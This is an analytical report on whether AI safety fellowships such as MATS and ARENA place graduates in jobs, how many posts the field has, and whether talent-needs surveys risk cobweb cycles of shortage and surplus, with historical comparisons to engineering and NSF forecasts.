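The table lists the main claims. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of its first four programs. ARENA surveyed participants on the last day of its winter course (ARENA 2026) and did the same in the summer. Chris Clay counted LinkedIn profiles across nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go*, and Anthropic gives a figure for its own fellowship. The claims by BlueDot, LASR Labs and Talos come from Thomas-Walters, who quotes them.

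| Program | Reported outcome | Out of how many | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security; 10% co-founders | Not stated | Not stated |
| MATS, 2021–23 | 49% working or interning on AI safety; 29% independent researchers | 72 of about 157 alumni | Survey, 46% response |
| ARENA, winter 2026 | 4 in hiring processes | 29 | Survey on the last day |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 6 with full-time AI safety jobs | 26 | Survey on the last day |
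| BlueDot | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not stated | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to AI safety or security | Not stated | Recruitment posts |
| Talos | 70%, apparently in relevant work | 58 of 83 | Donation appeal |
| Anthropic | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety | Not stated | Employer's own statement |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 80% in AI safety | 647 profiles | LinkedIn and personal judgement |

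More than half of the alumni didn't answer the MATS survey. Of those who did, 56 people, or 78%, had jobs or internships or were independent researchers. If none of the roughly 85 people who didn't answer worked in AI safety, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. The later figure of 80% suggests that the true share is towards the top of that range, but this is weak evidence because the method behind it is unknown. The independent researchers also had no employer, so counting them doesn't show that organisations were hiring.

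A newer survey doesn't settle the matter. MATS (2026) reports that 123 alumni chose to respond in the third quarter of 2025, and warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to do so. The summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to over 80%, depending on the cohort, but the accompanying table shows 83% to 100%. For the latest cohort, 18 people who had only just finished the main program, the table shows 94% at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI), which is hard to believe.

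ARENA has the clearest denominators because everyone who finished the course answered, but they did so on the last day of a five-week course, which is too early to count jobs. All six people with jobs in the summer had secured them before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes. ARENA credited two of these to the course and its London office and called them "counterfactual placements", although neither person had yet got the job. In the winter, 24 of the 29 participants were applying for jobs or planned to. Checking six months later whether they had found jobs would be far more useful than recording their intentions.

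The published evidence on governance fellowships is mostly examples. GovAI had a record 74 fellows in 2025 and says its alumni have gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents accounts by twelve of ERA's more than 200 fellows. Some fellows clearly reached influential employers, but a list of successes isn't enough to calculate what share did.

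BlueDot's 25% is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' figures, which imply that about 14% of the people BlueDot had taught worked full-time in AI safety, though "impactful roles" may include jobs in other fields. BlueDot's earlier study of its 2022 alignment course is much more informative. BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 participants already worked on AI safety when it accepted them, and found 123 doing so about two years later. It used survey answers and the career plans in their applications to estimate that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been in the field without the course. This suggests that about four in five would have come anyway, though perhaps later or less well prepared.

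Clay's tally covers the most programs, but its figures are rough. Clay estimated that the profiles represented a third to half of all alumni. Some belonged to people still on a fellowship. Clay used AI tools and quick personal judgements to decide who counted as working in AI safety, and called the result directional. A commenter noticed that Clay had found 218 people from MATS when MATS claimed 446, and suspected that many of the others had left the field and no longer mentioned the program. If none of the alumni missing from the whole tally worked in AI safety, the share of all alumni who did would be only 27% to 40%.

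### What MATS alumni credit to the program

In its 2024 study, MATS asked alumni what the program had contributed, which most such studies did not do. Of the 72 respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, or about 25 people at most. Only 8% said MATS had not helped them progress, while 49% credited it with better research or technical skills and 38% with credentials that employers could easily recognise.

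The study's main counterfactual figure is about publications, not jobs. About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong. When MATS asked about its influence, 78% answered that the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining the two answers hides an important difference, because someone who answered "possibly" may still think the work would likely have been published anyway. Another 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

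About 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without the stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the most significant answer, arguing that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research without help. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since they may have been willing to work unpaid because they expected the mentoring to make a big difference.

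Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He expected that its best applicants would have gone straight into a better job if they could have. He quoted Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation, who thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. A year is a substantial gain if the next few years matter most. Judging the program by speed also requires a different measure, which is how long fellows and similar applicants take to reach their first job.

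Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Its grantmakers may therefore know much more than the public does, but other programs can't learn from unpublished findings, and outsiders can't check them.

### Why a high placement rate can't confirm a survey

Suppose leaders report a shortage of researchers, and a program trains ten people who all get research jobs, giving it a placement rate of 100%. If six of them would have been researchers anyway, and three of the other four were hired over equally good candidates, the program has filled only one post that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone weaker.

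The rate would also be 100% if leaders had asked for managers and the same ten people became researchers. A low placement rate could also make an accurate survey look wrong. If leaders were right about a shortage of managers but a ten-week course failed to produce any, its graduates would struggle to find work.

Participants can estimate whether they would have got a job without a program, but only employers know who else they might have hired. The closest Thomas-Walters found to employer evidence was a statement by 80,000 Hours that, for 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate. This makes it more likely that the headhunters changed who got the job, but it doesn't show how good the next candidate was. In the comments, Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of the hire, who else had reached the final stage and what they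 would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied.

A program can still help an employer without adding anyone to the field. One commenter pointed out that a program's selection process saves employers some of the work of finding and assessing people. The 2025 MATS survey is consistent with this. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 alumni named skills, but 30 also named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. References and résumés can help an employer choose among existing candidates, but they don't relieve a shortage of skilled people.

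### How many posts are there for the graduates?

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Her review doesn't break this figure down by program, and it may not be independent of Kairos and Constellation's similar estimate of at least 2,000. Among the better-known programs, three MATS cohorts of about 120 make 360 fellows, ARENA's two courses produced 55, and GovAI had 74 in 2025. Pivotal, another research fellowship, had 38 places that year, according to a comment on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship*. Together, these programs account for about 527 people. If Żurek's total is right, the other 1,500 to 2,000 must come from other programs, probably including large part-time ones such as SPAR. Many of those people may not be looking for a full-time job.

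Żurek also reports acceptance rates below 3% at many fellowships, from research she had not yet published. Two large programs with public numbers are a little less selective. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to about 5.5% of its applicants and ARENA to 5.3%. (ARENA gives a higher count of people selected elsewhere, which would make its rate 6.1%.) The rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. Kidd put MATS's rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of those who started an application but about 7% of those who completed every stage. These rates count applications rather than people, so someone who applies to five fellowships and enters one adds four rejections to the total.

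The commenter who mentioned Pivotal guessed that acceptance rates had stayed roughly constant for two years because programs had grown along with interest. ARENA is an exception, since it kept about 30 places while its applications rose from about 280 to 370 and then to 571 over three consecutive courses. Low acceptance rates are evidence that people want training, but employers might still not need more graduates.

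The usual figure for the size of the field comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The author listed organisations and made an "intuitive guess" at the staff of each, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The estimates for active organisations in the two lists add up to 1,093, which matches the reported total.

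The counts are probably too low. The author listed 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but a commenter thought there were more than 40. The lists omit BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, and include hardly any independent researchers. Another commenter noticed that the author had revised the figures for earlier years upward since a similar count in 2022, and asked whether the true total might be 1.5 to 2 times as large. The author attributed the revisions partly to adding organisations and partly to using a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now.

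That assumption affects the growth rates too. The analysis gives 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. But the model assumes Anthropic has had 40 safety researchers since its founding in 2021, so its later hiring doesn't appear as growth. Comparing the 2022 estimate of 400 workers with the 2025 estimate of 1,100 gives 40% a year, though part of that increase comes from the longer list. Kidd used a growth rate of 25%.

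This comparison of graduates with posts starts from 2,250 graduates, the middle of Żurek's range. About 11% of the fellows in Clay's tally went on to another fellowship, and 23% of ARENA's summer participants already had a job lined up. If those shares hold for all 2,250, about 1,540 would be looking for work. The comparison also assumes that employers must replace a tenth of their staff each year.

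| Growth of the field in a year | Posts to fill, starting from 1,100 workers | Share of the 1,540 who could get one | Share if the field really has 2,200 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 341 | 22% | 44% |
| 25% | 385 | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 550 | 36% | 71% |
| 100% | 1,210 | 79% | All |

These shares are high estimates for any given field size and growth rate, because they assume that every post goes to a 2026 fellow and none to earlier graduates, experienced outsiders or people who never did a fellowship. They also ignore the posts taken by fellows who already had offers. For 80% of the 1,540 to find work, a field of 1,100 would have to double within a year, and a field of 2,200 would have to grow by 46%.

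The biggest uncertainty is the size of the field. Kairos and Constellation thought that a few thousand people did AI safety research. If the field has 3,000 workers and grows by 25%, it has 1,050 jobs to fill, enough for 68% of the job seekers. There could also be far fewer than 1,540 job seekers if most people on part-time programs are students or plan to keep their current jobs. Some fellows will live on grants, or work at universities and companies not included in the count. Even so, the fellows of 2026 will probably find it harder to get a job than MATS's early alumni did, because far more fellows are entering the market at once.

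### The hires that nobody has counted

The evidence is best for junior researchers. About 35 of the respondents to MATS's 2024 survey had jobs or internships in alignment research. Anthropic's figure is more persuasive, even without a total to compare it with, because Anthropic hired these people after watching them work for months. Research teams told MATS they wanted roughly this kind of researcher in the largest numbers, although the surveys may have had little to do with the hiring.

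There is almost no evidence on whether the people who were trained became senior supervisors. Programs report whether their alumni work in AI safety but seldom at what level, so someone managing eight researchers counts the same as a new assistant. Żurek points out that a shortage of leaders can also be hard to see from outside, because when an organisation can't find a new leader, one of its researchers may fill the vacancy out of duty.

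Security experts are just as hard to trace, since MATS's 80% figure combines safety with security. In policy, GovAI's list of destinations doesn't distinguish an internship in the US Senate from a senior advisory post there. Governance organisations also publish so little about their needs that matching their hires to a shortage would be difficult even if the fellowships published every alumnus's job title.

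Programs could fill some of these gaps cheaply. Most reject far more applicants than they admit, and they keep the applicants' scores. Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it, and checking how many in each group worked full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Much of the employment information is on LinkedIn, though programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores. The two groups should be similar because selection is so imprecise. In one senior researcher's review of 60 junior colleagues, one of the two who eventually did best had initially seemed below average.

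A single program could learn only a limited amount from this comparison. If 80% of 50 admitted applicants and 60% of 50 rejected ones worked in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points. The comparison could just detect a 20-point effect but not a 10-point one, so Thomas-Walters would prefer to pool several programs. Someone from ML4Good objected that the comparison would miss the top three people in a cohort, who may do more good than the other dozen combined. Thomas-Walters answered that those people are also the most likely to have succeeded without the program. Either could be right, so the comparison is more useful for deciding whether a program should admit ten more people than whether it should exist.

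Kidd objected on practical grounds to a different proposal, which was to admit strong applicants at random. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he thought a worse cohort would be too great a loss when there might be only a few years left to act. Neither objection applies to looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

Employers hold the rest of the missing data. Thomas-Walters asked readers for hiring records showing how long vacancies stayed open, how often employers advertised them again, how many people applied for each kind of job and why searches failed. Researchers could use such records to check whether the jobs that leaders called hard to fill became easier to fill after the training programs began.

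## Does acting on surveys cause cycles of shortage and surplus?

When leaders report a shortage in surveys, many people could start training for the same roles at once and finish after the need has passed, creating a surplus. The surplus could then discourage newcomers and bring the shortage back. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. It is a real danger for a field that relies on surveys, but no role in AI safety has clearly gone through a complete cycle so far.

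### Engineers who arrive too late

Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied the idea to American engineering graduates. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains the sequence. When demand jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958, employers compete for existing engineers because new ones take years to train. Salaries rise and employers complain of a shortage. The higher salaries attract more students, who graduate together about four years later, and employers will hire that many only at lower pay. People then talk of a glut, fewer students enrol, and after another four years engineers are scarce again.

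In Freeman's equations, first-year enrolment rises with engineers' starting salaries and falls as pay in other professions rises. Those salaries rise with spending on research and development and fall when more engineers graduate. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, extended the analysis to 1986 and found that it tracked enrolment well. First-year enrolment climbed from about 30,000 to 80,000 during the 1950s, dipped, recovered, dropped sharply in the early 1970s and peaked in 1982. The training delay may not have caused these swings, since federal research spending also fell in the early 1970s and later recovered.

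The cobweb model assumes that students judge engineering by what engineers earn now. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* draws on a textbook by the economist George Borjas, who calls this assumption questionable but finds strong evidence of cobweb cycles in many professions. 80,000 Hours advised readers to look at a profession's average pay over many years instead of its current pay. AI safety is too young to have such a long-run average, and the questions in its surveys have changed too often for the results to serve as a substitute.

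Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, replied that students do look ahead. In an earlier version of their model, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, students choose engineering according to the lifetime earnings they expect from it. A student who sees crowded engineering schools expects many competitors at graduation and is more likely to choose something else. Ryoo and Rosen reached their conclusion after trying several assumptions about how students form expectations, including one in which students consider only current pay. Enrolment still responded strongly to career prospects, but with smaller swings than a simple cobweb model would produce.

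Ryoo and Rosen also concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than the people in it. This is a serious objection to training people because a survey predicts a need for them. A large funder might know more, since it knows roughly how much it will spend on salaries next year. An adviser who passes on a survey answer usually doesn't know more than the leaders who gave it.

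Students find it harder to predict demand for their skills when training takes longer. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) studied American biomedical PhDs, which often take six years or more. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) roughly doubled between 1998 and 2004, from $13.7 billion to $28.1 billion, which raised demand for researchers. New enrolment followed current pay, as in a cobweb model, rising about 3.4% for each 1% rise in wages. It tracked the supply of funded places even more closely, with each extra NIH-funded traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship bringing in about one more student that year. Many of the new PhDs entered the job market just as funding stalled.

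AI safety resembles this case more than it resembles engineering, because many people enter through a funded fellowship. Funders could therefore create a surplus by paying for too many places, even if no applicant had read a talent-needs survey.

### The scientist shortage that never came

In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, warned that the country would soon lack scientists and engineers. *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) explains how NSF analyst Peter House calculated a cumulative shortfall of 675,000 graduates by 2006. The college-age population was about to shrink, and House assumed that a constant share of it would graduate in science or engineering. He used the record number of science graduates in 1984–86 as his estimate of future demand.

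Other forecasters made similar claims about PhDs. A widely reported 1989 book, which Ehrenberg discusses in *Academic Labor Supply*, predicted that the humanities and social sciences might have as few as seven candidates for every ten academic posts by the late 1990s.

A 1990 law cited House's number as a key justification for more spending on education, and House and a co-author later wrote that it had also helped justify a plan to double the NSF's budget. Outsiders had hardly checked the number. Wells (1992), in *NSF Review*, told Congress that the agency had named nine people as reviewers of the original study. Eight said they had given no formal review, and the ninth couldn't remember.

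President Bush's science adviser, Allan Bromley, doubted that the shortage was so large. He told Mervis that the smartest students would go wherever forecasters predicted shortages, which could cause dangerous "oscillations" between shortage and surplus. West (1992) reported in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* that by April 1992 experts were telling Congress that the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus. House replied that he had described a hypothetical situation and had never meant to forecast supply and demand.

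The forecast probably didn't cause much of that surplus. A student who read the study when it came out in April 1987 and started an engineering degree that autumn would have graduated in 1991 at the earliest, and someone aiming for a PhD would still have been studying in 1992. More likely, the projection was wrong about demand. Its effect on careers would have come later, through the students and programs the extra money supported.

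Teitelbaum, in *No Shortage of Shortages*, described how warnings of a shortage of scientists could eventually come true. If governments respond in ways that make scientific careers less attractive, talented students will choose medicine, law or business, and employers may end up with the shortage they feared.

The National Research Council advised the NSF in 2000 to stop producing official forecasts and to avoid "gap" models, which compare supply with demand but ignore how people respond to the difference. It warned that policies based on old evidence could do "too little too late, or too much too late". A National Academies summary of the same discussions was more favorable to gap models. According to the summary, they measure the problem that people's responses must solve, and the mistake is to assume that those responses will be slow.

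Talent-needs surveys have the same weakness, because a leader who says the field needs more researchers doesn't usually subtract the people already in training. The correction may also come more slowly than in engineering. When engineers become plentiful, next year's students can see that starting salaries have fallen, but an article about a shortage stays online after the shortage ends unless someone edits it.

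### How strong a response is too strong?

A simple model illustrates when a response overshoots. It isn't an estimate for any real role. Suppose employers have 100 openings a year and only 60 people enter the field in the first year. The next year's number follows this rule:

entrants next year = entrants this year + k × (openings − entrants this year)

The number k measures how strongly people respond to the gap. A shortage of 40 people brings in 20 more the next year if k is 0.5, and 60 more if k is 1.5.

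| k | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | The gap closes smoothly |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | The gap closes at once |
| 1.5 | 60 | 120 | 90 | 105 | Entrants overshoot, then settle |
| 2 | 60 | 140 | 60 | 140 | The same swing repeats |
| 2.2 | 60 | 148 | 42 | 169 | The swings grow |

Each year's gap is the previous year's gap times 1 − k. If k is 1.5, a shortage of 40 becomes a surplus of 20, then a shortage of 10, then a surplus of 5. The swings die out if k is between 1 and 2 and grow if k is above 2.

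Several organisations can produce a large combined k even if each is cautious. Say a careers adviser, a training program and a funder all read that the field is 40 people short, and each decides to bring in 20 more. Any one of them acting alone would have a k of 0.5 and would close the gap smoothly. Together they bring in 60 people, which makes k 1.5. With five such organisations, k would be 2.5.

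The responses add up like this only if they bring in different people. An adviser might recommend a program that the funder pays for, so the adviser, program and funder could all be responsible for the same 20 newcomers. The risk of a surplus is greater when separate programs respond to the same need. In 2026, Generator, Gen Stream and the new MATS track all offered routes into generalist or founder roles. They are small, but if each grew large enough to fill the whole shortage, together they would produce far too many graduates.

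Old information makes overshooting worse. Suppose k is still 1.5, but people respond to the previous year's gap because the survey took a year to reach them. If 60 people entered in each of the first two years, the yearly numbers of entrants are 60, 60, 120, 180, 150 and 30. With this extra delay, the swings grow whenever k is above 1, instead of only when it is above 2. The delay between a survey and its publication can therefore matter as much as how strongly people respond.

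Growth in job openings can prevent a surplus. If openings rise from 100 to 125 in the second year, all 120 entrants can find jobs. Syverson likewise notes that steadily rising demand for engineers can absorb each larger class. A slow response in supply can also prevent a cycle. Syverson describes a study of American lawyers that found supply adjusted too slowly for cobweb swings to appear.

The model leaves out people who keep looking for work. In the example with k at 1.5, 20 of the 120 entrants in year 2 find no job. If they apply again the next year alongside 90 newcomers, 110 people compete for 100 posts, although a count of new entrants alone would suggest a shortage. Estimating k for a real role would therefore require yearly figures for openings, new entrants and people still searching, and AI safety doesn't have these figures.

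### Three possible cycles

In a real cobweb cycle, the same job, defined the same way, would go from hard to fill to crowded and back. Each change would follow a training delay, and the second shortage would come after fewer people had entered the field.

Operations comes closest to such a cycle. Its 2018 shortage seemed to have eased by early 2020, and in January 2022 several people described a severe shortage again. But there is little sign that the easing had driven people away from operations work, and employers in 2022 mostly lacked senior staff.

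The shortage also eased in 2020, soon after the publicity of 2018, so much of the change probably came from people applying for different jobs without lengthy retraining. The publicity may well have helped ease the shortage, but growing demand better explains why it returned.

Employers may never have been short of junior technical researchers, even though leaders wanted more AI expertise in 2018 and fellowship graduates probably didn't outnumber the jobs open to them until later, by 2026. When yams and colleagues interviewed safety teams at large AI companies in 2024, the teams most wanted experienced Iterators, who could design and carry out a whole series of experiments. Few people can do that at the end of a ten-week fellowship.

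Newcomers haven't behaved as the cobweb model predicts either. Applications to ARENA doubled over three consecutive courses, when a crowded market should have discouraged people from applying. Newcomers are more like biomedical students, who went where there were funded places. Many applicants to AI safety programs may also care enough about the risks to accept poor odds, which would weaken the drop in entrants that the cobweb model depends on.

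In 2024 yams and colleagues noticed that many aspiring Connectors, who want to start new research directions, were applying to MATS and similar programs, while few organisations wanted to hire them. They suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. One interviewee complained that plenty of "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. In response to the interviews, MATS decided to favour Iterators, but by late 2025 most technical organisations it interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable.

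If those organisations can't find Connectors in 2027, the 2024 interviews may have contributed to the shortage. Connectors take years to develop, so a program that wanted more of them in 2027 should have started around the time employers were saying they didn't need them.

Even so, this may not be a cobweb cycle. Most of the organisations interviewed in 2024 would have made an exception for an experienced Connector with a strong record, so good ones may have been scarce throughout. According to Ryan Kidd, MATS hadn't been admitting fewer Connectors either. Employers expected demand for Connectors to grow because of AI, a cause unrelated to how many were trained.

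A co-author of the 2024 study had warned against treating its ranking as permanent and suggested reading it as a request for more Iterators and Amplifiers "for at least a few months". The co-author compared the work to tasting a soup and adjusting it. Frequent small corrections are a good way to avoid a cobweb because they keep k low and the information fresh. They work less well for people choosing a PhD, who can't adjust every few months.

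### Funding, growth and changing jobs

Money can change the number of openings much faster than training can change the number of candidates. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said it would give at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion in its first year. It had awarded $160 million by September, according to Fortune (2022). After FTX collapsed that November, some organisations stood to lose money they had expected in later years. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, learned that its April 2023 and April 2024 payments from a related foundation were on hold.

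A shock like this can create a surplus even if nobody has overreacted to a survey. In the model, suppose entrants exactly match the 100 openings, and a fall in funding then halves the number of posts. Fifty people are left without jobs, even though the number of entrants matched demand when they started. Forward-looking students would have made the same mistake unless they had foreseen the collapse. The National Academies discussion of Ryoo and Rosen's model similarly noted that trends are much easier to forecast than changes of direction.

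Government funding has had similar effects on American science. *Falling Behind?*, a Physics Today review of a later book by Teitelbaum, says that booms and busts in the number of new scientists often matched rises and falls in public funding. In principle, timing can distinguish a funding shock from a cobweb, because a loss of funding should affect many kinds of job within months, while a cobweb should affect each job after the time it takes to train for it. This is harder in AI safety because the Future Fund collapsed when people who had started training in the boom of 2021 might have been looking for work.

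Employers also redefine jobs when they can't fill them. The National Academies list several ways they do this, such as giving some of a scientist's tasks to technicians or accepting less qualified staff. Someone who co-wrote the 2024 MATS study predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements for managers if a lack of them began to limit its growth, and said that DeepMind had already done something similar by separating people managers from research leads. Such changes can end a shortage without any new training. When candidates are plentiful, employers can instead ask for so much that they still report a shortage.

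As an organisation grows, its shortage can move from one job to another. According to yams and colleagues, the founders of very small organisations can usually manage people themselves, but the need for Amplifiers becomes strong at about 20 staff. An organisation could therefore ask for researchers in one survey and managers in the next because it had hired the researchers, even if the field had trained exactly the right number of them.

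Some surpluses result from limits on hiring. A few larger organisations told MATS that internal rules on staff numbers had stopped them hiring even though they clearly had room to grow. Candidates for those jobs would have faced a crowded market regardless of the survey results.

### AI and junior research jobs

In late 2025, the organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. These teams were moving towards AI agents that build entire software features on their own.

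Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the AI produced, leaving tangled code that someone had to rewrite. AI may therefore raise the standard for entry-level jobs before it reduces their number.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether junior hiring has begun to fall. MATS kept expanding and Anthropic had been hiring some of its own fellows, but the job-posting figures combine three years, so they can't show a recent fall. The doubts people raised in 2026 about AI overtaking newcomers were guesses, not measurements of junior hiring.

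High rejection rates can't confirm the forecast, since an oversupply of fellows would also produce them. Continued hiring in 2026 doesn't contradict it, because the forecast period doesn't begin until late 2027. However, the forecast dates could be too late, because the interviewees based their estimates on the tools available in 2025.

Automation should produce a different pattern from a cobweb cycle. In a cobweb cycle, junior researchers become scarce again after fewer people train. If AI does the work they used to do, training fewer people won't create a shortage, and cutting the number of fellowships won't bring the jobs back.

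It could still cause a slower cycle among senior staff. People learn to choose promising problems partly by running many experiments and studying the results. If organisations stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain that experience, and the shortage of supervisors may worsen several years later, unless AI can take over supervision too. MATS recommended developing people who can work with increasing independence and eventually mentor others. That advice is sensible under either explanation, but it depends on employers giving beginners enough work to learn from.
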